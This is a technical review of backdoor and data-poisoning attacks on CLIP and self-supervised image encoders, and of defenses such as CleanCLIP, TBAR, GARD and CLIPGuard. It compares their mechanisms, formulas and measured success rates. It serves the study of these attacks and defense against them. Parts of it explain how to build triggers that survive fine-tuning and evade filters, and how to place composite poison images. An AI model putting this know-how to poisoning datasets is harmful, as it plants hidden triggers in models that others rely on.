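Another approach is to look for local outliers, meaning samples with few close neighbors in embedding space. *BadCLIP++* (Liang, Jing and colleagues, 2026), a study of persistent backdoors, describes one such filter, DAO. In principle, it could catch a poisoned pair even when the caption looks plausible, but it might miss a large batch of poisoned pairs that are close neighbors of one another. SafeCLIP's developers saw such clusters form at high poisoning rates and changed their image-only training to prevent them.

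### Fine-tuning on clean pairs

A person who downloads a finished model cannot change how its developers trained it. *CleanCLIP* proposes fine-tuning the model on pairs known to be clean, with this loss:

$$L=\lambda_1L_{\text{CLIP}}+\lambda_2L_{\text{self}}$$

The self-supervised part, $L_{\text{self}}$, matches each image with an augmented view, much as SimCLR does, and each caption with a reworded copy. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ weight the two parts. The idea is that a backdoor depends on a false link between a patch and a word, so learning about images and text separately should weaken that link.

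The researchers trained a ResNet-50 CLIP model from scratch on 3 million pairs from Conceptual Captions. They poisoned 1,500 pairs (0.05%) by adding a trigger to each image and replacing its caption with one about bananas. They then fine-tuned the model for ten epochs on 100,000 clean pairs. When the trigger was a visible patch, the attack success rate fell from 99.9% to 10.5%, and zero-shot ImageNet accuracy fell from 19.1% to 18.1%. When the trigger was a slight warping of the image, the attack success rate fell from 99.2% to 0.1%.

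Both parts of the loss are necessary. Fine-tuning with the ordinary CLIP loss alone left the patch working 99.8% of the time. The self-supervised loss alone cut this to 0.9%, but accuracy dropped to 13.1% because the model lost some of its ability to match images with captions. The method also depends on clean data. When the researchers used the combined loss for the original training, with the poison still present, the patch succeeded 91% of the time.

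Visible patches were the hardest triggers to remove when clean data was scarce. With only 10,000 clean pairs, the patch still worked 53% of the time, compared with 6% for a blended pattern. The attack also worked on OpenAI's original CLIP model, succeeding 94.6% of the time after the model was fine-tuned on 500,000 pairs that included 1,500 poisoned ones. CleanCLIP reduced that rate to 17% using 250,000 clean pairs.

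Training the image encoder on 50,000 labeled ImageNet images instead reduced the patch attack's success rate to 0%. This suits a user who wants a classifier for particular categories, but the model loses zero-shot classification.

### Triggers that survive fine-tuning

The backdoors in these tests used arbitrary triggers, such as a small colored square. BadCLIP, an attack from 2024, instead optimizes its trigger patch so that an ordinary CLIP model already places patched images near the images and captions of the target category. BadCLIP++ also gathers the patched images into a tight cluster at the center of the target category and chooses training images whose captions already lie near the target. It keeps each original caption and inserts a phrase about the target, so mismatch filters have less to detect.

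Such a trigger is hard to remove because it relies on features the model also uses to recognize ordinary images. If a patch activates the same features as a real banana, fine-tuning on clean banana photographs preserves both those features and the backdoor. By contrast, an arbitrary patch's link to bananas can fade during fine-tuning because nothing in the clean data reinforces it.

Liang and colleagues express this through gradients. Let $L_b$ be the loss on triggered images with the attacker's captions, which is low when the backdoor works. One step of clean fine-tuning changes it by at most

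$$\Delta L_b\le-\eta\,\langle g_b,g_c\rangle+\tfrac{1}{2}\kappa\eta^2\|g_c\|^2$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $g_b$ and $g_c$ are the gradients of the backdoor loss $L_b$ and the clean loss, and $\kappa$ bounds the curvature of $L_b$. Fine-tuning must raise $L_b$ to remove the backdoor. When the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, their inner product is positive, so the first term lowers $L_b$, and the second term is negligible for small steps. Clean fine-tuning then leaves the backdoor intact or strengthens it. The researchers proved that the gradients do not oppose each other when triggered embeddings are close enough to the target category, but the proof covers only small changes to the weights.

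They tested this on OpenAI's ResNet-50 CLIP model, which they fine-tuned on 500,000 pairs, 1,500 (0.3%) of them poisoned. The table gives the attack success rate on ImageNet before and after four defenses. CleanerCLIP extends CleanCLIP with systematically altered captions, and TSC adds symmetry constraints to the fine-tuning.

| Defense | Ordinary patch | BadCLIP | BadCLIP++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.00% | 98.81% | 99.99% |
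| Ordinary fine-tuning | 64.52% | 92.50% | 99.99% |
| CleanCLIP | 17.13% | 89.60% | 99.98% |
| CleanerCLIP | 38.77% | 1.61% | 96.32% |
| TSC | 93.89% | 96.57% | 99.99% |

According to the paper's abstract, BadCLIP++ had a success rate above 99.90% under all nineteen defenses in the study, including RoCLIP and SafeCLIP. The result for CleanerCLIP contradicts this, so the claim is at best approximate. Three tools for detecting backdoored models flagged BadCLIP++ in 10% to 30% of tests and clean models in 0% to 10%.

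These results probably overstate what an attacker could do by publishing data alone. The standard recipe for BadCLIP++ includes extra loss terms that keep triggered images aligned with their captions and the weights close to their original values, and only someone who controls training can add them. Liang and colleagues removed such terms in a test on other models, and poisoned data designed with ResNet-50 still gave a ViT-B/32 model a backdoor that worked 98.7% of the time in a linear probe. They applied no defense in that test, so it doesn't show whether a backdoor trained without the extra terms would survive fine-tuning.

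Success rates for the original BadCLIP after CleanCLIP vary widely between studies and are hard to interpret without knowing the model and the clean data. In *GARD*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) also poisoned 1,500 of 500,000 pairs and applied CleanCLIP to a ResNet-50 model, but only 20% of attacks succeeded afterwards, compared with 90% in the table above. They used mushrooms as the target instead of bananas. On a ViT-B/32 model, 77% of attacks succeeded after fine-tuning with 500,000 clean pairs, and 99.9% after fine-tuning with 20,000 ImageNet images.

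### Subtracting the backdoor from the weights

Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, start by making the backdoor stronger. They fine-tune the poisoned model on a small set of triggered images with the attacker's captions, and record how the weights change. Then they move the original weights the opposite way:

$$\hat\tau=\theta_{\text{stronger}}-\theta_{\text{poisoned}},\qquad\theta_{\text{clean}}=\theta_{\text{poisoned}}-\alpha\hat\tau$$

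The researchers choose the step size $\alpha$ by checking results on a validation set. Their method, TBAR, works only if moving along $\hat\tau$ changes how the model handles triggered images and little else. One experiment suggests that it does. A direction they calculated from a poisoned ImageNet model also removed the same patch backdoor from a CIFAR-100 model, reducing the attack's success rate from 99.9% to 0.02%.

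With 1,500 triggered examples, TBAR reduced the BadCLIP attack's success rate on a large CLIP model (ViT-L/14) from 99.97% to 0.14%, while zero-shot ImageNet accuracy fell from 74.8% to 72.7%. After CleanCLIP, which used 100,000 clean pairs, the attack still succeeded 73.6% of the time and accuracy fell to 70.6%. Training the model directly to get the triggered examples wrong worked about as well as TBAR at first, but accuracy often dropped sharply after one or two epochs.

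A defender rarely has examples of the trigger, so Abdelraheem and colleagues also tried using a substitute. They found it with DECREE, which searches a model for a small pattern that gives different images similar embeddings. With this substitute, attacks on ViT-L/14 still succeeded 15% of the time when the trigger was an ordinary patch and 1% when it was a blended pattern. They could not use this approach against BadCLIP, because DECREE does not detect that backdoor. The method's best result therefore depends on having examples of the trigger, which a victim of BadCLIP would probably lack.

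### Searching for weak spots

GARD needs neither the trigger nor the target. Wang and colleagues reasoned that a backdoored encoder should be unusually sensitive to certain changes in an image, and that a defender can search for such changes directly. For each clean image $x$, GARD looks for two altered versions whose embeddings differ as much as possible from the original's. One has a slight change to every pixel, and the other has a 32 × 32 pixel patch in the middle. GARD then fine-tunes the encoder $f$ to undo the difference, with this loss for each altered version $x'$:

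$$L=1-\mathrm{sim}(f(x'),f(x))$$

Training treats $f(x)$ as fixed, so the altered image's embedding moves toward the clean image's embedding. The ordinary CLIP loss on clean pairs preserves the link between images and text.

GARD's patch doesn't have to resemble the real trigger. In a model with a BadCLIP backdoor, the trigger was a 16 × 16 patch in the corner and the target was "mushroom". GARD created a larger patch in the center without this information, and it increased the average probability of "mushroom" more than that of any of the other 999 ImageNet categories.

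GARD reduced the success rates of all six tested attacks to below 1% on both CLIP models. For BadCLIP on ViT-B/32, success fell from 99.94% to 0.82%, and ImageNet accuracy rose slightly, from 60.6% to 61.0%. On ResNet-50, however, accuracy fell by up to 6 points. GARD's clean data came from ImageNet, the dataset used to measure accuracy, so these figures may be too favorable. In a test of image-text retrieval that used ordinary captioned images as the clean data, BadCLIP's success fell from 100% to 1.9% and retrieval accuracy fell from 81.0% to 78.9%.

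GARD was also tested against attackers who knew the whole procedure. One repeatedly simulated GARD during training and adjusted the backdoor to survive it. Another trained the model to hide the sensitivity that GARD checks for. GARD reduced both attackers' success rates to below 1%, whether they started from BadCLIP or from BadVision, an attack that changes the whole image slightly. The tests did not include BadCLIP++.

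The method's main weakness is that it needs a lot of clean data, with no poisoned images in it. When the repair used 1,000 images instead of 20,000, the BadVision attack still worked 88% of the time. Adding one triggered image with the attacker's label to the 20,000 clean ones raised the BadCLIP attack's success after repair from 0.8% to 19%. Adding two raised it to 69%, and adding twenty raised it to 99%. A defender therefore can't safely take the repair data from the same unchecked web collection as the original training set.

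### Removing the trigger from the image

Some users can only send images to a model and receive embeddings. For them, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP*, propose CLIPGuard, which repairs each image and leaves the model alone. It divides the image into a grid, masks one cell at a time and measures how far the embedding moves. Where it moves most, a segmentation model outlines possible triggers. CLIPGuard fills in each outlined region to match its surroundings and calculates a score:

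$$\text{score}=\alpha\,\Delta e+\beta\,\Delta\mathrm{sim}$$

Here $\Delta e$ is the change in the embedding, $\Delta\mathrm{sim}$ is the drop in similarity to the captions the model had ranked highest, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. If the score exceeds a threshold, CLIPGuard keeps the filled-in version.

The researchers fine-tuned ViT-B/16 models on data in which 10% of the images were poisoned, a much higher rate than in the other studies. On STL-10, a set of images in ten categories, CLIPGuard reduced BadCLIP's success from 98.2% to 3.3%, but accuracy on clean images fell from 88.6% to 81.7%. Printing misleading words in an image, an attack that requires no poisoning, succeeded 95.3% of the time without CLIPGuard and 5.0% with it. Results on a ten-category subset of ImageNet were similar, but the STL-10 figures are probably more reliable because accuracy on the ImageNet subset was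 only 56% to 62% before any defense, which is low for ten easily distinguished categories.

CLIPGuard takes about 0.2 seconds per image on STL-10 and about a second on the ImageNet subset. Its first threshold depends on the dataset, and a user with no examples of the trigger may struggle to choose a good value. An attacker who knew the method might spread the trigger thinly across the whole image so that no region stood out. The researchers tested a semi-transparent overlay, and the attack's success fell to about 6%, but they did not design a trigger to evade CLIPGuard.

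The table compares the six defenses. Accuracy costs are in percentage points and come from different models and datasets.

| Defense | Clean data needed | Access needed | Knowledge of the trigger | Cost | Test against an attacker who knew of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoCLIP | None | Control of training | None | 3 points of zero-shot ImageNet accuracy, more at its stronger setting | Limited: false captions from look-alike categories |
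| SafeCLIP | None | Control of training | None | About 30% more training time, almost no accuracy | Yes: one attack, which failed |
| CleanCLIP | About 100,000 pairs | Weights | None | 1 to 10 points | Not by its developers; BadCLIP++ later kept 99.98% success |
| TBAR | A validation set, plus clean images if the trigger is unknown | Weights | 1,500 triggered examples or a good reconstruction | Up to 6 points | None reported |
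| GARD | 20,000 images, free of poison | Weights | None | 43 minutes on one GPU, up to 6 points | Yes: two strategies, both reduced below 1% |
| CLIPGuard | None | Embeddings only | None | 0.2 to 1 second per image, 3 to 7 points on STL-10 | None reported |

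## How can unlabeled images plant a trigger in a vision encoder?

The attacker has no captions or labels to falsify, so they have to choose pixels that make a self-supervised encoder embed any image with the trigger close to images of the target category. A classifier that a user later trains on the embeddings will then confuse the two, even if all its labeled images are clean.

### A patch on one category

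In 2021, Saha and colleagues planted a trigger by pasting the same small, colored square patch on many unlabeled images of one category, such as Rottweilers. Training matches two augmented views of each image, and a dog can look quite different in them because one crop may contain its head and the other its legs. The patch is rigid and looks nearly the same wherever it appears. Saha and colleagues hypothesized that the encoder learns to detect the patch because doing so makes the views easy to match, and links it to Rottweilers because it appears on nothing else.

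The researchers tested the attack on ImageNet-100, a random selection of 100 ImageNet categories. In each run, they put a 50 × 50 pixel patch at random positions on about 650 images of one category, or 0.5% of the dataset. They trained encoders from scratch with several methods and repeated this for ten pairs of category and patch. They then trained a classifier for each encoder on a clean 1% of the labeled data and pasted the patch on every validation image.

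They counted false positives, meaning images from other categories that the classifier assigns to the target category. The validation set has 50 images in each of the 99 other categories, so the maximum is 4,950. Accuracy alone would be less informative, because a patch also lowers it by covering part of the image. With a clean MoCo v2 encoder, the patch lowered accuracy from 49.9% to 47.0%, but the errors were not concentrated in the target category.

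| Training method | Matches two views | False positives, clean encoder | False positives, poisoned encoder | Range over ten pairs | Poisoned encoder's accuracy without the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | Yes | 23 | 461 | 96 to 1,480 | 50% |
| BYOL | Yes | 15 | 1,442 | 289 to 3,682 | 62% |
| MSF | Yes | 13 | 830 | 14 to 2,520 | 60% |
| Jigsaw | No | 47 | 58 | 5 to 88 | 20% |
| RotNet | No | 49 | 63 | 13 to 154 | 20% |
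| Masked autoencoder, fine-tuned | No | 13 | 82 | 13 to 291 | 65% |

On average, the patch sent about 9% of the other categories' images to the target with MoCo v2, 29% with BYOL and 17% with MSF, a variant of BYOL that also pulls each view toward similar images. Results varied greatly between target categories, but each category had its own patch, so the experiment can't show whether the category or the patch caused the variation. Training the classifier on 10% of the labels instead of 1% raised the averages to 606, 1,872 and 1,491 images, respectively.

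Jigsaw trains a network to put shuffled pieces of an image in order, and RotNet trains one to recognize the angle of a rotated image. The patch had almost no effect on either, as the hypothesis predicts for methods that don't match views. But these encoders were also poor, and a weak encoder may fail to learn the association for other reasons. The masked autoencoder is a better comparison because its accuracy was high, and its false positives still stayed below 2% of the maximum. However, Saha and colleagues froze the other encoders but fine-tuned the whole masked autoencoder on clean labeled images, which may have erased part of the backdoor. The autoencoder was also a vision transformer, whereas the view-matching encoders were ResNet-18s. So it is still unclear whether masked training itself resists the attack.

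The attack needs a fair number of poisoned images. With MoCo v2, poisoning the whole category (1% of the dataset) produced 1,683 false positives, while poisoning 0.05%, or about 65 images, produced close to the same number as a clean encoder. Distilling the encoder poisoned at 1% on clean images later removed nearly all of its false positives.

### Does the patch have to appear in both views?

The attack might also work because random cropping sometimes keeps the patch in one view and cuts it out of the other, so that pulling the two views together ties the patch directly to the dog. Saha and colleagues tested this by giving one branch of MoCo v2 the patched image and the other branch the clean original. False positives fell from 461 to 52. In case the encoder needed more examples to learn to recognize the patch, they then added images from random categories with the patch in both views,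 which resulted in 47 false positives. Mismatched views therefore can't explain most of the attack's success.

The control doesn't rule out this mechanism for every attack. Both views in the control still showed the same dog, so the encoder could match them while ignoring the patch. Composite-image attacks prevent this by placing the trigger and the target object in separate parts of one picture.

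The patch also has to be limited to one kind of image. When Saha and colleagues put it on a random 5% of the dataset, ten times as much poison as before, accuracy on patched images was only 5 points lower than a clean encoder's.

The encoder seems to learn something broader than one category. When the researchers patched every Rottweiler image in the full ImageNet collection, 0.1% of the data, the five categories with the most false positives were all dog breeds. Rottweiler itself received 1,013 false positives, about 2% of the possible total, whereas a similar number of poisoned images had reached 34% on ImageNet-100. With CLIP, the number of poisoned images mattered more than their share. The share may matter too in this case, but the larger dataset also gave the classifier many more similar breeds to choose from.

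### Triggers designed to survive augmentation

A patch is visible, and cropping can remove it. Li, Pang and colleagues (2022), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, designed a trigger called CTRL to avoid both problems. They separate an image's brightness from its color, convert the color channels into a sum of wave patterns of different frequencies, and strengthen two of those frequencies. Converting back gives an image with a faint, repeating color pattern. People are not very sensitive to these color changes, and almost any crop contains some of the pattern because it covers the whole image.

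With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, CTRL succeeded 62% to 85% of the time, depending on the training method. A randomly placed patch succeeded 33% to 53% of the time, and a patch fixed in one corner did no better than chance. CTRL's headline success rate of 99% required a pattern five times as strong at test time as in the poisoned images.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization*, identified another obstacle. Contrastive training pushes different images apart, including the poisoned ones, and this weakens the link between a shared trigger and the target category. Their attack, BLTO, uses a neural network $g_\psi$ to compute a separate faint change for each image, and trains it against a simulated victim:

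$$\max_{\psi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{sim}\big(f_\theta(t_1(g_\psi(x))),\,f_\theta(t_2(x_r))\big)\right]\quad\text{with }\theta\text{ trained on the poisoned data}$$

Here $x$ is any image, $x_r$ is an image of the target category, $t_1$ and $t_2$ are random augmentations, and $f_\theta$ is the simulated victim's encoder. The attacker poisons some target images with the current $g_\psi$, trains $f_\theta$ on them for a while, adjusts $g_\psi$ so that triggered images move closer to the target, and repeats. The trigger changes no pixel by more than 8 of 255 brightness levels. At a 1% poisoning rate, BLTO succeeded at least 96% of the time on ImageNet-100 with each of three training methods, although the attacker had simulated only one of them.

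Later tests weakened both results. Li and colleagues had left blurring, a standard part of SimCLR, out of their augmentations. When Sun and colleagues added it, CTRL's success rate on ImageNet-100 fell from 35.6% to 1.0%, while BLTO's stayed at 99%. *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2025) then compared all three triggers with blurring included. The table shows success rates on ImageNet-100, and each range covers the study's training methods. The percentages in the first row are converted from average false positives.

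| Study | Poisoning rate | Blurring | Patch | CTRL | BLTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saha and colleagues | 0.5% | Yes | 9–29% | | |
| Li and colleagues | 1% | No | 6–10% | 20–39% | |
| Sun and colleagues | 1% | No | 6–14% | 36–47% | 96–99.8% |
| Chen and colleagues | 0.5% | Yes | 34–70% | 0.1–4.7% | 32–78% |

The simple patch did far better in the latest comparison than in the papers that proposed replacements for it. Li and colleagues shrank the images to 64 × 64 pixels and used a much smaller patch, which may have weakened the attack. Chen and colleagues also trained for 300 epochs, compared with 200 for Saha and colleagues. The choice of target could explain some of the difference too, since BYOL's results in the original study ranged from 6% to 74% between pairs.

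Another problem with BLTO, Chen and colleagues report, is that its pattern resembles the target category so closely that clean encoders already make the intended mistake 80% to 90% of the time. Their detailed figures support this for CIFAR-10, where poisoning raised success by only 9 to 18 points, so much of BLTO's success there doesn't depend on a backdoor. On ImageNet-100, the same figures imply a rate of about 9% to 31% for clean encoders, and poisoning added 23 to 47 points. Sun and colleagues, however, list a rate of only about 10% for clean CIFAR-10 encoders, possibly because the two studies tested them with different triggers.

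### Choosing images without labels

All these attackers need images of one category. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *How to Craft Backdoors with Unlabeled Data Alone?*, consider someone who hosts an unofficial copy of a large unlabeled dataset and can't tell what its images show, for example because they are microscopy images. Adding a patch to randomly chosen images fails because the patch ends up on images from every category.

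Their first solution is to group the images automatically by the embeddings of an existing encoder and poison one group. On CIFAR-10, a good grouping took 87% of its images from one category, but the method sometimes produced groups little better than a random choice. The second solution looks for a tight group that stands apart from everything else. To choose $M$ images, it gives each image $x$ a score:

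$$\text{score}(x)=\sum_{x^+\in P_x}f(x)\cdot f(x^+)-\sum_{x'\in N_x}f(x)\cdot f(x')$$

$P_x$ contains the $M$ images closest to $x$, and $N_x$ contains the next $M$. The attacker finds the image with the highest score and poisons the images in its $P_x$. On ImageNet-100, without subtracting the second sum, only 39% of the chosen images shared a category and the attack succeeded 2% of the time.

With the full score, 99.7% of the chosen images came from one category. Wang and colleagues poisoned 0.6% of the data, and the attack succeeded 74% of the time with SimCLR, 50% with MoCo v2 and 72% with BYOL, compared with 1% to 7% when the images were chosen at random. With SimCLR, an attacker who knew the labels succeeded about as often (75%). The attack also succeeded 55% of the time with DINO, an earlier version of the approach behind DINOv3. Choosing the images took about ten seconds on one GPU.

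This attacker gives up some control because the data determines the target. When Wang and colleagues measure success, they treat whichever category receives the most triggered images as the target. The attacker also needs the whole dataset and a way to get people to use the altered copy, which is more than someone who posts a few hundred pictures online would have.

### How the trigger mixes with real features

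A classifier trained on labeled data can learn a trigger as a separate shortcut to the target label. In self-supervised training, the trigger only works if triggered images end up among real images of the category. Li and colleagues explain how this happens with a simple model of CTRL. Suppose the embedding of an image $x$ with trigger $r$ is a mixture:

$$f(x\oplus r)=(1-\alpha)f(x)+\alpha f(r)$$

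Let $x^+$ and $r^+$ be the image and trigger as they appear in the second view. Matching the two views then means increasing

$$(1-\alpha)^2f(x)\cdot f(x^+)+\alpha^2f(r)\cdot f(r^+)+\alpha(1-\alpha)\left[f(x)\cdot f(r^+)+f(r)\cdot f(x^+)\right]$$

The last term grows as the trigger's embedding approaches that of the target category, so training moves the two embeddings closer even when both views contain the trigger. Treating $\alpha$ as fixed is probably too simple, because the model would then also predict a link when only one view has the trigger, contrary to Saha and colleagues' control. A real encoder can reduce $\alpha$ by learning to ignore a patch that doesn't help it match the views.

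From this model, Li and colleagues derived a lower bound on the average similarity between a triggered image of another category and a clean image of the target:

$$\alpha-\frac{\epsilon}{2(1-\alpha)}$$

The number $\epsilon$ measures how far two views of an image are from having identical embeddings. If $\epsilon=0.1$, the lower bound on similarity rises from 0.40 at $\alpha=0.5$ to about 0.55 at $\alpha=0.78$, then falls back to 0.40 at $\alpha=0.9$. A trigger that is too strong obscures the features that connect the poisoned images to their category. A falling lower bound doesn't prove that similarity falls, but the experimental results are consistent with a fall. As the researchers strengthened the trigger, CTRL's success rate on CIFAR-10 rose to 100% and then dropped to zero, while a comparable attack on supervised training stayed near 100%.

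In a second paper, *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2023) compared contrastive and supervised training more closely by examining the nearest neighbors of clean target images in embedding space. With MoCo on CIFAR-100, about 31% of these neighbors were poisoned images, roughly the same share as clean images of the target category. After supervised training, poisoned images were no more common among the neighbors than images of unrelated categories. A 2026 survey, *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning*, likewise describes such attacks as changing the arrangement of embeddings as well as the classifier's final decision.

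The mixing also happens gradually. Li and colleagues trained classifiers on the outputs of successive layers of a poisoned encoder. From the earliest layer they tested to the last, accuracy rose from 64.5% to 83.1% and attack success rose from 15% to 86%. During contrastive training, the loss on poisoned images fell about as fast as the loss on clean ones, whereas in supervised training the loss on poisoned images often dropped almost to zero within a few epochs. Anti-Backdoor Learning, the filter that missed nearly all clean-label poison in CLIP, relies on that early drop. Set to isolate 1% of CIFAR-10, it caught 92.8% of the poisoned images in supervised training but only 2.4% in contrastive training.

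## Why does random cropping help the attacker?

Self-supervised methods that match two random crops of an image rely on both crops showing the same thing. An attacker can exploit this with a composite image that has a dog on one side and a trigger on the other. When one crop shows the dog and the other shows the trigger, training pulls their embeddings together.

### Joining two photographs

*PoisonedEncoder* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2022) was the first to use composites for targeted poisoning, with no trigger. Suppose the attacker wants a classifier to label one photograph of a truck as "deer." They join the truck photograph to various photographs of deer, called reference images, and publish the composites. They don't need to know the encoder's architecture, its loss or the rest of its training data.

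Liu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 encoders from scratch with SimCLR on CIFAR-10, adding 500 composites (1%) made from one target photograph and 50 reference images. They then trained a linear classifier on clean data from another dataset, and repeated the experiment with ten random targets. The attack succeeded in eight of ten trials on STL-10, nine of ten on a face-mask detection task and five of ten on satellite images. The average similarity between the target and the reference images was 0.69, compared with 0.18 for a clean encoder. With the full ImageNet as training data, the attack on face-mask detection worked in seven of ten trials, but at a 1% rate it used about 13,000 composites to change the label of one photograph.

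The composites had the target on the left, right, top or bottom. Each arrangement succeeded in only four to six of the ten STL-10 trials when used alone.

To turn the attack into a backdoor, Liu and colleagues replaced the target photograph with many different photographs carrying the same patch. The STL-10 classifier then labeled 96.5% of patched test images "airplane," as intended. But the patch was large, covering about a tenth of each 32 × 32 pixel image.

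### Where should the trigger go?

On larger images, many crops miss a small trigger or include part of the target object along with it. *Data Poisoning based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) presents CorruptEncoder, an attack designed to maximize the chance of useful pairs of crops. The attacker cuts an object, such as a dog, out of its photograph and pastes it and the trigger onto an unrelated background. Removing the original background keeps the encoder from linking the trigger to, say, the lawn behind the dog.

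For square crops of side $s$, let $p_1(s)$ be the probability that one crop lies entirely inside the object, and $p_2(s)$ the probability that the other contains the whole trigger and none of the object. The attacker doesn't know the crop size, so Zhang and colleagues average over all sizes up to the composite's shorter side, $S$:

$$p=\frac{1}{S}\int_0^S p_1(s)\,p_2(s)\,ds$$

They proved that $p$ is highest with the object in a corner and the trigger in the middle of the remaining space. If the two are side by side, the composite should be exactly as tall as the object, because extra height only adds crops of empty background. The best width is a compromise, because a narrow composite leaves little room for a crop around the trigger, while a wide one produces many crops that show neither the trigger nor the object. The best width, calculated numerically, is about twice the object's, and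 the attack's measured success also peaked there.

The probabilities are easy to calculate for a slightly different layout. A 224 × 224 reference image sits to the left of another 224 × 224 image with a 50 × 50 trigger at its center, and random cropping takes two square crops of side 112.

A crop's left edge can start anywhere in a range of 448 − 112 = 336 pixels. The crop stays inside the reference image only if its left edge starts in the first 112, which happens with probability 1/3. The crop's vertical position doesn't matter.

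The other crop must stay in the right half and contain the trigger, which occupies pixels 87 to 137 of that half in both directions. Measured within the half, the crop must therefore start between pixels 25 and 87, a range of 62. The probability is

$$\frac{62}{336}\times\frac{62}{112}\approx0.10$$

Multiplying by 1/3 gives about 3.4%. Either view can be the one that shows the trigger, so about 6.8% of pairs are useful.

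Training uses crops of many sizes, and averaging over them as in the integral, again with both crops the same size, gives about 2.1% for one order and 4.2% if either order counts. Some training settings also rule out crops as small as those in the example, which cover 12.5% of the composite. If crops must cover at least 20%, the smallest square has a side of about 142 pixels. Two crops of that size make a useful pair more often, about 14% of the time, because any crop that large in the right half contains the trigger. Crops that cover more than half of the composite can't fit inside either image.

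Zhang and colleagues tested CorruptEncoder on 100 ImageNet categories, using MoCo v2 to train ResNet-18 encoders from scratch for 200 epochs. They added 650 composites (0.5% of the training images) made from three reference objects. With a linear classifier for the same 100 categories, the attack succeeded 96.2% of the time, averaged over three trials. Liu and colleagues' method reached 76.7% with the same three reference images. CorruptEncoder's success rate was 89.9% on a different set of 100 ImageNet categories, 89% on flowers and 72.1% on pet breeds.

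The attack can fail if the trigger changes the reference object's embedding too much. The dog's embedding may then no longer be close to those of other dogs, so matching the trigger to it doesn't help the attacker. An improved version, CorruptEncoder+, uses a fifth of the composites to join the reference images to other pictures of the same category. With five such pictures, the attack's success rate on pet breeds rose from 72.1% to 93.6%.

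### Making the encoder ignore the rest of the picture

A photograph of a panda still has the panda's visual features after an attacker adds a patch. Chen and colleagues argue that earlier attacks did too little to suppress such features, and they designed their attack, Noisy Alignment, to do so.

Let $u$ be the embedding of a reference image, scaled to length 1, and $v$ the embedding of the patched panda. We can split $v$ into a part along $u$ and a remainder at right angles to it:

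$$v=\alpha u+v_\perp,\qquad\alpha=v\cdot u$$

By Pythagoras, $\|v\|^2=\alpha^2+\|v_\perp\|^2$, so the similarity between the two embeddings is

$$\mathrm{sim}(v,u)=\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{\alpha^2+\|v_\perp\|^2}}$$

If $\alpha=0.6$ and $\|v_\perp\|=0.8$, the similarity is 0.6. Either doubling $\alpha$ or halving $\|v_\perp\|$ raises it to 0.83. The attacker therefore gains as much from weakening the panda's features as from strengthening the link to the dog.

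The same split shows what a later classifier does. Leaving out constants, a linear classifier gives category $k$ the score

$$w_k\cdot v=\alpha\,w_k\cdot u+w_k\cdot v_\perp$$

where $w_k$ is the vector of weights for that category. The first term favors "dog," but the second may favor "panda" by more. It also changes from picture to picture, so the trigger works reliably only if $v_\perp$ is small for all of them.

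When embeddings have a fixed length, alignment and suppression are the same goal, since $\alpha$ can grow only if $\|v_\perp\|$ shrinks. Chen and colleagues describe them as separate goals, which is still useful for choosing the training images. Noisy Alignment places each reference image beside a whole photograph from an arbitrary category, with the trigger in the center of the photograph, as in the worked example. The crop with the trigger might show a panda in one composite and a car in the next, but the other crop always shows the target category. The encoder can match these pairs only by using the trigger and ignoring whatever surrounds it.

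Chen and colleagues added about 650 composites (0.5%) to ImageNet-100 and trained ResNet-18 encoders from scratch for 300 epochs. The attack succeeded 84.8% of the time with MoCo v2, 71.4% with BYOL, 97.1% with SimSiam (a simpler relative of BYOL) and 64.8% with SimCLR. When they instead gave the encoder the trigger and reference images directly as a pair, which requires control of training, the attack succeeded 96% to 99% of the time with all four methods. For SimCLR, that was about 33 percentage points higher than when the attack relied on random crops to produce the pair.

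Noisy Alignment also outperformed CorruptEncoder+ in these tests, but suppression may not be the only reason. Noisy Alignment used about 650 reference images, as many as it used composites, whereas CorruptEncoder was designed to need only a few. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, Noisy Alignment's success kept rising until it had about 1,000 reference images.

### Why do the measurements disagree?

The table shows results for MoCo v2 on ImageNet-100 with 0.5% of the data poisoned. The success rates are again converted from Saha and colleagues' average number of false positives.

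| Study | Epochs | Patch width | Patch on target object | CorruptEncoder | Noisy Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saha and colleagues | 200 | 50 pixels | 9% | | |
| Zhang and colleagues | 200 | 40 pixels | 5.5% | 96.2% | |
| Chen and colleagues | 300 | 50 pixels | 50.9% | 55.1% (improved version) | 84.8% |

For the patch attack, Zhang and colleagues' 5.5% agrees reasonably well with the original study, but Chen and colleagues' 50.9% is much higher. Besides the differences in the table, Chen and colleagues scaled all embeddings to the same length before training the classifier. Any of these differences could have helped the attack, but neither team tested them separately. The choice of target probably doesn't fully explain the gap, because even the most successful of Saha and colleagues' ten pairs reached only 30% with MoCo v2.

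The timing of the measurement partly explains CorruptEncoder's lower score. Chen and colleagues reported the attack's success rate at the end of training, but when they tracked it during training, it reached 60% to 80% within the first 50 to 100 epochs and then often declined. They suspect that later training spreads embeddings more evenly, which weakens the link between the trigger and the reference object. Even the peak was well below 96.2%, so a difference in targets, images or code must account for the rest of the gap.

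*Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger drop. The team trained ResNet-18 encoders on CIFAR-10 for 600 epochs, with 1% of the data poisoned and "truck" as the target. PoisonedEncoder and CorruptEncoder both succeeded about 10% of the time, which is chance for ten categories. Noisy Alignment succeeded more than 88% of the time with all four training methods.

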